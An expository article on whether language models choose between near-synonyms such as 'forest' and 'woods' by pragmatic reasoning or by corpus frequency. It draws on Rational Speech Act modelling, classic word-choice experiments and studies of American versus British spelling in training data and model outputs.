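# Whether language model outputs reflect pragmatic reasoning or frequency-based retrieval

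## Near-synonyms and the possible explanations of a word choice

The English words "forest" and "woods" both denote land covered with trees, and many sentences can use either. They are near-synonyms, which are words that have almost the same core meaning but differ in implication, in the attitude they express, in style, or in the words they usually appear with. Someone who writes "we got lost in the forest" rather than "the woods" may have done so because the place was large and wild, or because "forest" came to mind first.

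A language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produces either "forest" or "woods" when it writes about a wooded place. There are two broad accounts of how it does this. One is that the output reflects pragmatic reasoning, which means choosing or interpreting words by considering the speaker's purpose, the listener and what else the speaker could have said. The other is that it reflects frequency-based retrieval, which means producing the word that was most common in the training text, either overall or in similar contexts. Retrieval here does not mean looking up documents. The accounts are less opposed than they sound, because people wrote the training text and often had a purpose when they picked "forest" over "woods".

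### How near-synonyms differ

*Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (Edmonds and Hirst, 2002) describes in detail how near-synonyms differ. Edmonds and Hirst wanted a program that could pick the right word when translating or generating text. They hold that absolute synonyms, which a writer could swap in any context without changing the effect, hardly exist outside dialect pairs and technical terms such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck". Near-synonyms are very common, and they differ in four broad ways.

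Some near-synonyms differ in denotation, or what they literally pick out. Wine that seeps from a barrel comes out continuously, while wine that drips comes out intermittently. The difference between "forest" and "woods" is less clear. Edmonds and Hirst quote a usage guide that describes a wood as smaller and less primitive than a forest and usually nearer to civilization, and a forest as often having game or wild animals in it. They also count what a word merely implies as part of its denotation. "Slip" implies inadvertence more strongly than "mistake" does, and "error" suggests guilt without asserting it. Such hints are peripheral to a word's meaning, and it is usually hard to tell whether the speaker intended them.

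Other pairs differ in style ("drunk" and the formal "inebriated") or in attitude. A speaker can call the same person "skinny" to show disapproval, "slim" to be kind or "thin" to be neutral. The remaining differences are structural. People face a daunting task but not a daunting job, and cattle die but do not pass away. Edmonds and Hirst treat these restrictions as independent of the words' meanings. A program that had only recorded which words go together would therefore get "daunting task" right, so the choice between "task" and "job" is a poor test of whether a model considers its reader. The choice between "skinny" and "slim" is a better test because the right word depends on the writer's purpose.

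Edmonds and Hirst use granularity, the level of detail at which a meaning is described, to decide how close two words must be to count as near-synonyms. At a coarse level, "forest" and "woods" have the same meaning, and both link to a single concept that other languages also have words for. German "Wald" covers forests and some of what English speakers call woods. The English words differ only at a finer level, where Edmonds and Hirst describe each word by its contrast with the others. A forest is larger and wilder than woods or a copse, but this comparison uses no absolute standard of size or wildness. Hirst had earlier sketched a related account in *Near-synonymy and the structure of lexical knowledge*, in which the two words share one concept but have different prototypes, located at different points in a space with dimensions such as size and wildness. A speaker picks the word whose prototype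 most resembles the place in question. Hirst conceded that this account is easy to describe but hard to make computationally precise.

On either explanation, choosing a word involves comparing it with its near-synonyms. Edmonds and Hirst held that a good text generator must be able to "reason about the potential effects of every available option". Their prototype program, I-Saurus, did this with an explicit lexicon of differences between near-synonyms and a list of preferences about what to express. Nobody wrote such a lexicon for a language model, and whether the model has learned to do something equivalent is an open question.

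### How a language model arrives at a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. After "they lost the path in the", "woods" might get 0.3 and "forest" 0.2, with the rest spread over "fog", "dark" and thousands of others. The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

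The probabilities depend on everything in the context, which can include an instruction, a description of the reader and several pages of earlier text. Contextual probability, how likely a word is given the words before it, can therefore differ sharply from overall frequency, how often the word occurs in a body of text regardless of context. After "in this neck of the", "woods" is close to certain, however common "forest" may be elsewhere. The remark that a model "only predicts the next word" does not settle whether its word choices reflect pragmatic reasoning or frequency-based retrieval, because it describes only the form of the output. The calculation that turns this context into probabilities could be anything from a near-copy of a familiar phrase to a comparison of what each word would convey.

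Two stages of training shape that calculation. In pretraining, the model processes a very large, mostly web-derived body of text, the pretraining corpus. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. The procedure minimises the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens). That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the process that generated the text, so pretraining rewards the model for matching writers' word choices, whatever the reasons for them.

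Preference training comes later and makes highly rated responses more likely. People, or a model of their preferences, rate each response as a whole, so training can also change the probability of words that no rater had an opinion about. For example, if raters favour descriptions with a slightly literary tone, and such descriptions contain "forest" more often, then "forest" may become more probable.

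### Four explanations of the same word

Suppose a model has just written "forest" in a description of a large, wild tract of trees.

The crudest explanation is overall frequency. If "forest" is more common than "woods" in the corpus, a model with no other information would tend to write "forest". Modern language models don't choose words by overall frequency alone, since any model that can finish "in this neck of the" is using context. But overall frequency could still decide the choice where the context gives little guidance, so any test has to account for it.

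Contextual probability is a more serious candidate explanation. Writers presumably use "forest" more often when the surrounding sentences mention wolves or a three-day walk than when they mention a housing estate. A model that has learned this association will write "forest" in the appropriate places. Those writers chose the word for a purpose, but the model may only be reproducing the pattern of their choices.

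Another possibility is that the model, as it writes, compares alternatives, meaning the other words a speaker could have used in the same place. The comparison might happen inside the network before it produces the scores, or in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. In either case, the effect each word would have on the reader in this particular situation would influence the choice. This is the explanation that fits the definition of pragmatic reasoning.

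The model may also write "forest" because preference training made the word, or the style it belongs to, more probable than it was in the corpus. Raters have purposes too, but these concern responses in general and may not suit the reader of a particular response.

All four could act at once. For example, preference training could shift the probabilities set by context, and the model could also compare alternatives when context doesn't settle the choice.

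### Purposes that are already in the text

Contextual probability blurs the distinction between reasoning and retrieval. Selecting a word because it was common in similar contexts counts as retrieval by definition. But if people in those contexts chose their words with a listener in mind, the pattern that the model reproduces reflects their reasoning.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They imagined a corpus by speakers who each hold some beliefs about the world and who choose sentences that convey information without costing too much effort. A model trained on the corpus never sees the beliefs. It sees only text, averaged over all the speakers. Merrill and colleagues proved that the text probabilities nevertheless reveal which sentences entail which others, where x entails y if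 y is true whenever x is. Their condition is

P(xy) / P(x$) = P(yy) / P(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. The left side measures how likely y is to follow x, relative to the text stopping after x. The right side measures the same thing for y repeated straight after itself. Repeating a sentence adds no information, so if y is exactly as unattractive after x as it is after y, then x must already have conveyed it. Someone who has said "I have two cats" gains nothing by adding "I have a cat", and speakers who avoid wasting words will rarely add it. In this way a fact about meaning becomes a fact about frequency.

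The proof concerns an ideal model whose probabilities are exactly right. Merrill and colleagues also estimated how much text it would take to get the same information by counting. Four-word sentences would require about 10^10 sentences of text, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would require about 10^17, or ten million times as much. A table of counts therefore cannot hold the relevant patterns except for very short texts, and a model that captured them for longer texts would have to generalise. It is unclear how a model would do this. One efficient way to predict people who choose their words carefully might be to compute something like what they compute, in which case there would be less difference between copying the result of reasoning and doing the reasoning.

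Two years later, some of the same researchers tested the condition on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2, all from 2023 or earlier. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a score built from the formula distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly, on several collections of ordinary sentence pairs. Models that predicted text better also tended to do better on these collections. But the score worked in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In theory, speakers avoid sentences already entailed by what they have just written, yet the models usually assigned such sentences higher probabilities than others.

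The probable reason is that people repeat themselves, often to explain. When the researchers searched books, Wikipedia, news and reviews, they found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences, depending on the source, followed logically from the five sentences before them. A speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000. The models had apparently learned the patterns of human writing, including those the theory had left out, as contextual probability should reflect. These experiments tested whole sentences, so they provide little direct evidence about the choice between "forest" and "woods". They do suggest that models pick up traces of human purposes through next-word prediction, and that tests of pragmatic reasoning need care when they base their idea of a purposeful speaker directly on theory.

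### Grice's maxims

That idea of a purposeful speaker comes mainly from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that speakers normally observe a cooperative principle, which means they contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided the principle into maxims under four headings. Quantity requires as much information as the purpose needs and no more. Quality forbids saying what one believes false or lacks adequate evidence for. Relation requires relevance, and Manner requires clarity, brevity and order. He compared conversation to two people mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects to receive four, "rather than two or six". Grice also asked why people follow the maxims. One answer, which he found dull but adequate as far as it went, was that they learned to as children and never lost the habit.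 He hoped to show that following the maxims is also reasonable, but admitted that he was not sure he could. He therefore left open whether human speakers follow the maxims from habit or from reason, and the same question was later asked about language models.

### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model expresses Grice's account mathematically. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) begins with a literal listener, an imaginary person who hears a word, rules out everything it is not true of and divides belief among the remaining possibilities, equally if none was likelier to begin with. A speaker then favours words to the extent that they would lead this listener to the intended meaning. In the paper's example, there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If the speaker means the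 blue circle, "circle" would lead the listener to it every time and "blue" only half the time, so in the simplest version of the model the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue".

For near-synonyms it helps to add that some words come to mind more readily than others. van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, write the speaker's rule in a form that does this:

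P(word | meaning) ∝ P(word) × L(meaning | word)^λ

P(word) is the word's prior, which for "forest" and "woods" can represent its frequency. L(meaning | word) is the probability that the literal listener arrives at the intended meaning on hearing the word. The exponent λ is a rationality parameter. At 0, only the prior affects the choice, and as λ increases, the speaker more strictly picks the word the listener will understand best. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each word's probability is its product divided by the sum of the products for all the alternatives.

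Other versions put frequency elsewhere in the formula. Scontras and colleagues subtract a cost for each word, and their rationality parameter multiplies both the cost and the listener's part. The cost can be length or effort, but Merrill and colleagues noted in 2022 that it can also be corpus frequency. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) takes the cost from a language model, which can be estimated from data so that attested wording has a lower cost. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, interpret the RSA cost as a speaker's standing preference for fluent and available forms. With λ at 1 and the negative logarithm of frequency as the cost, the two versions give identical numbers. In any of these versions, a pragmatic speaker can favour common words, so evidence that frequency affects a model's choice is not evidence that purpose has no effect.

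### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that "woods" is three times as frequent as "forest", which gives priors of 0.75 and 0.25, and that λ is 1. A speaker wants to refer to a large wood. In one scene, it is the only wood in view, so both words identify it. In the other, there is also a small wood nearby, which can be called "woods" but not "forest".

| | "forest" | "woods" |
|---|---|---|
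| Prior | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Large wood alone:** literal listener finds it | 1 | 1 |
| Prior × listener | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the word | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Small wood added:** literal listener finds the large one | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prior × listener | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Probability of the word | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the first scene, the listener's part is the same for both words and cancels out, so the speaker follows frequency exactly. In the second, "woods" could refer to either of two places, so its product falls by half and the probability of "forest" rises from 0.25 to 0.40. "Woods" is still the more likely word. Someone who recorded only the more likely word in each scene would conclude that the speaker ignores the listener, even though the listener's part changed the probabilities substantially in the second scene.

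Sensitivity to purpose appears in the change between the scenes. The odds of "forest" against "woods" rise from 1:3 to 2:3, and they would double whatever the priors were, because both scenes share the same prior. If "woods" were thirty times as frequent as "forest", the probability of "forest" would rise only from about 0.03 to 0.06. That difference is easy to miss in a small sample, but it reflects the same degree of sensitivity. With the original 1:3 odds, raising λ to 2 multiplies the odds by four instead of two and brings the probability of "forest" to 0.57, making it more likely than "woods". The more likely word therefore depends on both frequency and rationality, and a single scene is not enough to separate their effects.

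The example assumes that "forest" is plainly false of the small wood, but dictionaries draw a less clear boundary. Suppose the literal listener takes "forest" to fit the small wood to a degree of 0.2, where 1 is a full fit. Then "forest" reaches only 0.36. A small shift in an experiment may mean that the speaker gives little weight to the listener, or just that the two words overlap more than the experimenter thought.

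van Tiel and colleagues also define a speaker who does without the listener altogether and merely says true things, favouring the words that come readily to mind. Both words are true of the large wood, so this speaker would say "forest" with a probability of 0.25 in both scenes. People do not seem to be quite like that. In an experiment with 255 participants, van Tiel and colleagues showed vases of red and black marbles and asked for a description in words of the chance of drawing a red one. They then checked how well different speakers predicted the answers of participants whom they had set aside. If each expression had a sharp threshold for truth, the speaker who considered the listener predicted far better than the merely truthful one: on a scale where the best model scores 0, they scored −6.4 and −63.2.

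With graded meanings, in which each expression fits some probabilities better than others, the gap was much smaller, at 13.8 points, though still more than twice its standard error. A graded meaning already contains much of the pattern of use, which leaves less to be explained by considering the listener. A similar difficulty arises with a language model whose contextual probabilities record how people use each word.

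The form of the speaker's rule also does not show when the weighing took place. A common kind of preference training rewards highly rated responses and penalises the model for straying from its pretrained probabilities. Ideally, this training makes each response's probability proportional to its pretrained probability times an exponential of its reward. If raters scored responses by how well the raters could recover the intended meaning, and the reward equalled the logarithm of L, the trained model would follow the RSA rule, with its pretrained probabilities as the prior and a λ that depends on the strength of the penalty. It could do so whether or not it compared the words while writing.

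A useful test therefore changes the listener or the situation and keeps the rest fixed. Wu and Cai recount a 1987 study in which people described postcards of New York scenes to a partner. They used place names alone once they believed the partner was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions when the partner was not. The overall frequency of the place names was the same in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference. A similar shift in a language model's output would also rule out overall frequency, but contextual probability, a comparison of alternatives and preference training would remain possible explanations.

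## Choosing a word by counting web text

Before neural language models, researchers wrote programs that chose between near-synonyms using only counts of how often words occur near each other. The programs had no representation of a reader or a purpose, so their scores give a rough idea of how well frequency alone can reproduce a writer's choices.

The scores come from a gap-filling test that Edmonds (1997) introduced in *Choosing the Word Most Typical in Context Using a Lexical Co-occurrence Network*. The researcher takes a real sentence, deletes a word that belongs to a set of near-synonyms, and gives the program the sentence and the set. The program succeeds if it restores the deleted word. For example, it must choose between "error", "mistake" and "oversight" to complete a sentence in which some economists think a policy "would be a big ___". Edmonds aimed to find the most typical word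 for the context, which he acknowledged is a weaker goal than finding the best one.

He picked seven sets whose members had few other senses and took the test sentences from the 1987 *Wall Street Journal*. His baseline always chose the most frequent word in the set. This was right 74.2% of the time for "job, task, duty", because "job" dominates that set, and 33.5% of the time for "error, mistake, oversight".

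### A network of neighbouring words

Edmonds collected his counts from about 2.7 million words of the 1989 *Wall Street Journal*. In a corpus that small, most of the words in a test sentence rarely or never occur near the candidate words, so he added indirect evidence. For example, "learn" did not occur near "task" significantly often, but "difficult" was linked to both, so "learn" could count as weak evidence for "task".

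The program links each candidate to the words that occur near it more often than chance would predict, links those words to their own neighbours, and so on. To score a word in the sentence as evidence for a candidate, it follows the shortest path between the two. If the path from the candidate w₀ to the word w_d has d links, the score is

sig(w₀, w_d) = (1/d³) × [t(w₀, w₁)/1 + t(w₁, w₂)/2 + … + t(w_{d−1}, w_d)/d]

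where t is the t-score, a measure of how strong the evidence is that two words occur together more often than by chance. A direct neighbour keeps its full t-score. With one word in between, the program adds the first t-score to half the second and divides by eight, which gives 0.41 for "learn" as evidence for "task". It then sums the scores of all the words in the sentence and picks the candidate with the highest total.

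In one sentence, a team's most urgent ___ was to learn whether Chernobyl pointed to safety flaws at other plants. The journalist had written "task", but the program chose "job", which scored 5.52, against 4.40 for "task" and 2.21 for "duty". Part of the error came from "safety", which raised the score for "job" because "job safety" is a common phrase, even though "job" has a different sense in that phrase.

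Using only direct neighbours, the program did worse than the baseline on all seven sets. With indirect links and the best settings for each set, it beat the baseline significantly on five. It fell short of the baseline on "job, task, duty", with 68.9%. Its best scores averaged 55.7%, against 50.7% for the baseline. Edmonds could not run a human study, so he could not say how well people would do.

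### Associations counted on the web

Inkpen (2007), in *A Statistical Model for Near-Synonym Choice*, kept the seven sets and the 1987 newspaper but took the counts from about a terabyte of web pages. With so much text she could do without indirect links. Her program skips common function words such as "the" and looks at two words on each side of the gap. For each candidate c and each neighbour w, it computes their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

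PMI(c, w) = log₂ [C(c, w) × N / (C(c) × C(w))]

C(c) and C(w) are the number of times c and w each occur in the corpus, C(c, w) is the number of times they occur within a span of five words in the same order as in the sentence, and N is the size of the corpus. PMI is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and it rises by 1 each time that frequency doubles. The program adds up the PMI values for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total.

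Either "forest" or "woods" could fill the gap in "The dense ___ sheltered wolves". In a hypothetical corpus of a billion words, "forest" occurs 100,000 times and "woods" 300,000 times.

| Neighbour (total count) | Near "forest": expected by chance / found | PMI | Near "woods": expected by chance / found | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dense" (50,000) | 5 / 160 | 5 | 15 / 120 | 3 |
| "sheltered" (20,000) | 2 / 4 | 1 | 6 / 12 | 1 |
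| "wolves" (40,000) | 4 / 64 | 4 | 12 / 96 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **10** | | **7** |

The program chooses "forest". "Wolves" occurs near "woods" more often than near "forest", but "woods" is three times as common overall, so its association with "wolves" is weaker. Dividing by C(c) removes the candidate's overall frequency from the score. The baseline uses only overall frequency, so it would choose "woods". A careful writer might also choose "forest", since forests are wilder than woods, but the calculation has no term for wildness or for what a reader would understand.

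Counts can still reflect such differences. Inkpen cites earlier work on "boat" and "ship", in which "boat" went with rivers, lakes and fishing, and "ship" with seas, cargo and war. A dictionary writer could infer from these associations that boats are generally smaller. Other associations indicate the right word without revealing any difference in meaning. Wang and Hirst (2010), in *Near-synonym Lexical Choice in Latent Semantic Space*, point out that people write "national forest" but not "national woods", although "national" has nothing to do with size, wildness or distance from civilization. A program receives the same credit for filling either kind of gap correctly.

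Inkpen's program restored the original word in 66.0% of cases on average, against a reported baseline of 44.8%. That baseline is probably too low. Gardiner and Dras (2007), in *Exploring approaches to discriminating among near-synonyms*, could not reproduce her baseline figures. Her figures differ most from Edmonds's for "settle, resolve", where she gives 37.0% and he gives 62.2%. With only two candidates, always choosing the same word scores below 50% only if that word is the rarer one in the test sentences, so her baseline seems to have used the wrong word. Measured against Edmonds's figures, counting improves accuracy by about 15 points rather than 21.

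She also gave 350 of the sentences, 50 from each set, to two native speakers of English. They restored the original word 79.7% and 80.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the program on the same sentences. The two speakers agreed with each other in 78.5% of cases.

### Five-word sequences

Adding up pairs of words can miss longer phrases. Islam and Inkpen (2010), in *Near-Synonym Choice using a 5-gram Language Model*, used Google's Web 1T data, which gives the number of times each sequence of one to five words occurred in about a trillion words of web text. Google left out sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times.

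The program puts each candidate into the gap and estimates how probable the resulting text is. One test sentence contained "carry a heavier tax ___ during 1987 because". For the candidate "burden", the program starts with the probability of "burden" after "carry a heavier tax". It multiplies this by the probability of "during" after "a heavier tax burden", then by that of "1987" after "heavier tax burden during", and continues through the fourth word after the gap. Each probability is roughly the count of the five-word sequence divided by the count of its first four words. If the table lacks a sequence, the program uses a shorter one. The program chooses the candidate that makes the text most probable, which here was "burden", the word in the newspaper.

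This program is also a language model, but unlike a modern one, it looks up the counts in a table and considers at most four words on each side of the gap. A chatbot writing from left to right, however, doesn't have the words after the gap.

The table gives the percentage of original words restored. The baselines are Edmonds's, and the last column gives the two judges' scores on a smaller sample.

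| Set | Most frequent word | Network | Web word pairs | Five-word sequences | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| difficult, hard, tough | 40.1 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 63.2 | 70, 76 |
| error, mistake, oversight | 33.5 | 48.9 | 61.5 | 78.7 | 84, 84 |
| job, task, duty | 74.2 | 68.9 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 92, 92 |
| responsibility, burden, obligation, commitment | 36.6 | 45.3 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 82, 76 |
| material, stuff, substance | 62.8 | 64.6 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 82, 74 |
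| give, provide, offer | 45.7 | 48.6 | 52.7 | 55.8 | 68, 70 |
| settle, resolve | 62.2 | 65.9 | 76.9 | 70.8 | 80, 90 |
| **Average of sets** | **50.7** | **55.7** | **66.0** | **69.9** | **79.7, 80.2** |

These averages give each set equal weight. Over all 31,116 test sentences, the scores were lower, at 65.3% for the five-word method and 61.7% for the word-pair method, because "give, provide, offer" is the hardest set and supplies more than a third of the sentences. On the sentences the judges saw, the five-word method scored 66%, barely above the word-pair method. The remaining gap of about 14 points does not isolate the contribution of human reasoning, because the judges could draw on the whole sentence and a lifetime of reading, while the program used eight words at most.

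Wang and Hirst closed part of the gap without trying to model a reader. They compressed a table of word co-occurrences into a few hundred dimensions and trained a classifier on the newspaper's 1989 sentences. The classifier averaged 74.5%. On "give, provide, offer" it reached 75.4%, higher than either judge, though the judges had only 50 sentences from that set. Training on a newspaper's back issues may simply let a program predict the paper's word choices better than an outsider can.

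### Where counting does badly

The seven sets turned out to favour Inkpen's method. Gardiner and Dras rebuilt it with Web 1T counts and tested it on 60 sets of near-synonyms. On the 52 sets whose words did not differ in attitude, it scored 69.95% against a baseline of 69.71%. On the other eight, such as "bad, insecure, risky, high-risk, speculative", the two scores were 59.51% and 59.52%.

Results varied more across sets than the averages suggest. The program scored at least 20 points above the baseline on 16 sets and at least 20 points below it on nine. It did best where the words in a set were about equally frequent and worst where one word dominated. We would expect this from a score that cancels overall frequency, because frequency is the most useful information when one word is nearly always right.

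Gardiner and Dras expected words that differ in attitude to be easier to predict. If anything, they were harder, although the difference was significant in only two of four runs. One possible reason is that clues to a writer's attitude are spread over the document, further from the gap.

Gardiner and Dras followed this up with film reviews in *Predicting Word Choice in Affective Text* (2015). Always choosing the most frequent word was right 72.3% of the time on the sets of candidate words used for development. The word-pair method scored 18.6 points lower, and a model of three-word sequences 18.1 points lower. Web text may be a poor guide to how reviewers write, and these sets, which came from a usage guide, included more candidates than the earlier ones.

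Classifiers trained on the reviews did much better. One based only on which words appeared in the same sentence beat the baseline by 6.8 points across all sets, and by 15.9 points on sets whose words differed in attitude. Gardiner and Dras also tried broader clues, including the review's overall sentiment and who wrote it, and their best version gained 10.1 points. Contextual frequency can therefore predict some choices of attitude if the context includes the right information.

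### What the gap-filling test rewards

The test counts only the author's original word as correct. Edmonds acknowledged that authors are not always typical, and Inkpen that several candidates can be perfectly good. The errors that Islam and Inkpen list include "resolve the burning question", where the journalist had written "settle", and "a political mistake", where the original was "error", though few readers would object to either choice. In Inkpen's experiment, the original word was among the program's top two choices 88.5% of the time.

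Inkpen's judges could give more than one answer if several words fitted well, but they did so for only 5% of sentences. This suggests that people usually feel one word is best. But the judges often disagreed about which word was best, so a firm preference is not evidence that the alternative is wrong.

Other tests accept more than one answer. *Swords* (2021) records which words people consider acceptable substitutes in a given context. This is fairer to a program that chooses a sensible alternative, but it still does not vary the writer's purpose.

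For testing pragmatic reasoning, the fixed purpose is a more serious flaw than the single right answer. Each test sentence appears once, with its author's original purpose. The test never requires the same description first to flatter someone and then to criticise them, or first for a child and then for a specialist. The words around the gap may also hint at the author's purpose, so a program can score well without inferring it. A program that took the reader into account would lose a point whenever it chose a better word than the journalist's. A high score is therefore compatible with both pragmatic reasoning and frequency-based retrieval.

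### Synonyms in language models

The gap-filling test remained in use after the counting programs had fallen out of use. *Assessing the Helpfulness of Learning Materials with Inference-Based Learner-Like Agent* (2020), for example, applied it to BERT, a neural model Google introduced in 2018. A newer approach uses minimal pairs, test items that differ only in the factor under study. In *Evaluating Pretrained Causal Language Models for Synonymy*, Ivan, Ramisch and Nasr (2025) built 200 items around nouns with several senses. One item takes the sentence "She plays the character of a factory worker" and replaces "character" with either "role" or "quality". Both are synonyms of "character", but only "role" fits this sense.

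The models were OLMo, in versions with one and seven billion parameters, and Amber, with about seven billion. All date from 2023 or 2024 and had only been pretrained. Ivan and colleagues computed the perplexity of each sentence, which is lower when the model assigns its words higher probability on average, and counted an item as correct if the sentence with the suitable synonym had the lower perplexity. The three models were right on 83.5% to 85% of items, compared with 50% for guessing. Two human annotators scored 88.2% and 89.5%.

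Accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 70% when the synonym came in a new sentence after the original, beginning either "This role" or "This quality". When the original sentence was followed by "Character is a synonym of", the models usually failed to continue with a correct word. In about half of its answers, the smaller OLMo model repeated a word from the prompt or a form of one. Sampling ten continuations instead of taking the most probable one produced correct synonyms much more often, so the models gave these words some probability even when another word was more probable.

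Unlike the counting programs, the models could handle whole sentences that need not appear in any table, but these results do not show them choosing between near-synonyms for a purpose. "She plays the quality of a factory worker" is wrong in meaning for any reader, whereas "forest" and "woods" can both be right. Perplexity is itself a measure of contextual probability, so a correct answer does not show how the model arrived at it.

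## American or British English: variants with the same meaning

"Colour" and "color" mean the same thing, so the speaker in the Rational Speech Act model would choose between them by frequency alone, as in the earlier example with a single large wood in view. Pairs like this show the effect of frequency when meaning gives a writer no reason to prefer one form. A considerate writer might still choose the spelling to suit the reader, using "colour" for a British reader and "color" for an American one.

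### How much of the training text is American

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms by hand from linguistic references and web word lists. They kept only pairs in which one American form corresponds to one British form. Most pairs differ in spelling, like "center" and "centre". The rest are different words for the same thing, like "elevator" and "lift". The paper gives inconsistent figures for these vocabulary pairs, with a count of 275 but a share of 21%, which would be about 380 pairs.

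For each pair, Nayeem and Rafiei divided the count of the American form by the combined count of both forms. If a corpus contains "color" 750 times and "colour" 250 times, the American share is 75%. They did this for six corpora of the kind developers use for pretraining, and American forms were the majority in all six.

| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | Documents classed as American |
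|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (unpublished novels) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (mixed sources, sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (mixed sources, sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

The last column comes from DiAlign, a method that Nayeem and Rafiei devised to cover grammar and phrasing as well, such as "on the weekend" against "at the weekend". DiAlign splits a text into sequences of two to five words and looks up how frequent each one is in American and in British books. A sequence three times as frequent in American books has a log ratio of log₂ 3, or 1.58. DiAlign multiplies this ratio by a weight, which is the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum. The weight here is 0.5, so the sequence adds 0.79 to the American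 total. Sequences containing a word from the list of pairs count 1.5 times as much. DiAlign labels the text with the variety that has the higher total. On 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC, the label was right 93.2% of the time.

The vocabulary figures are less reliable than the spelling figures because many of the words have other senses. "Lift" is also a verb, and Nayeem and Rafiei dropped "mail" and "post" from one later count because "post" usually meant an online post. Spelling is also ambiguous, though less so, because some British publishers write "organize".

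Two other studies also found that American forms predominate in C4. In *On the Effects of Regional Spelling Conventions in Retrieval Models*, Chari, MacAvaney and Ounis (2023) found that 70% of the documents with only American or only British forms were American. In *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) took words from a list of spelling variants and counted every pair that occurred in the same text. Both words were American in 74.6% of pairs and British in 14.7%, and 10.8% of pairs were mixed, so about 80% of the words in these pairs were American. The three estimates for C4 run from 70% to 80%. They count different things, and the last gives extra weight to long texts with many such words, but American spelling is at least twice as common as British in all three.

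### From the training text to the output

American forms are also more common than British ones in the data for later training. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public datasets that developers can use to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or give responses people prefer. Of the 28.9 million variant forms they found, 76.2% were American. In the datasets for preference training and safety, 80.9% were American. Companies also train on private data, which may have a different mix.

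They next examined the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs an average of 2.65 tokens for the American spellings and 2.77 for the British ones. For vocabulary, the averages are 2.21 and 2.57. Eight of the nine tokenizers split American spellings into fewer tokens, and the ninth, from the Italian model Velvet, showed no significant difference. Part of the gap may reflect length, since "colour" and "travelling" have more letters than their American counterparts. A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how its tokenizer splits these words. StableLM-2 comes from a British developer, but its tokenizer splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

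To find out whether the models themselves favour American forms, Nayeem and Rafiei wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. They computed the average negative log probability per token and kept only the pairs with equal token counts, so that sentence length in tokens could not explain the result. They tested five models, each before and after post-training, the stage that includes preference training. All ten versions gave the British sentences lower probability on average, and the gap was larger after post-training for all five models. This is consistent with the even stronger American majority in the preference data, but Nayeem and Rafiei point out that only a controlled experiment could show that post-training caused the change.

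Finally, they looked at what models write. They took questions from the encyclopedic Natural Questions and the more conversational ELI5, and removed any that contained a word from their list. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 answered in about 50 words, once when asked for English and once for British English. DiAlign then labelled the answers.

When the prompt asked only for English, DiAlign classified 66% to 79% of answers as American, depending on the model. The share of American documents in the six corpora was similar, at 72% to 80%, as we would expect if the models reproduce the mix they learned from. The match is weak evidence, though, because a 50-word answer may contain nothing distinctively American or British, and DiAlign still classifies it.

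Asking for British English lowered the American share in every model, but much more in the seven larger models than in the three small ones. In the larger models, the share fell by 24 to 34 percentage points on the encyclopedic questions and by 30 to 42 on the conversational ones. GPT-4o's share, for example, fell from 79% to 45% on the first set and from 77% to 35% on the second. In the small models, which have between 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, the share fell by 3 to 8 points.

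Unlike overall frequency, contextual probability can explain this change, because text that follows a mention of British English is presumably more likely to have British spelling. The instruction also specifies which variety to use, so the model doesn't have to infer anything about its reader. Some of the answers that remained American may be labelling errors, since DiAlign's 93% accuracy was measured on news stories and short encyclopedic answers may be harder to classify.

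### Hints that the text or the reader is British

A British spelling earlier in the text is a less direct cue than an instruction. Nielsen and colleagues tested whether it affects later spelling, using T5, a gap-filling model that Google trained on C4. One of their prompts was "My preferred words are flavour, ___, and tree". They compared the probabilities of "harbour" and "harbor" in the gap, then replaced "flavour" with "flavor" and compared them again. They used about 16,000 word combinations and several sentence templates. In some versions, ten neutral words separated the cue word from the gap.

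Because T5's training corpus is public, they could also check how often spellings match in C4 itself.

| First word | Chance that the second matches, T5 | Chance that the second matches, C4 |
|---|---|---|
| American, adjacent | 86% | 91% |
| British, adjacent | 61% | 62% |
| American, further apart | 83% | 93% |
| British, further apart | 52% | 73% |

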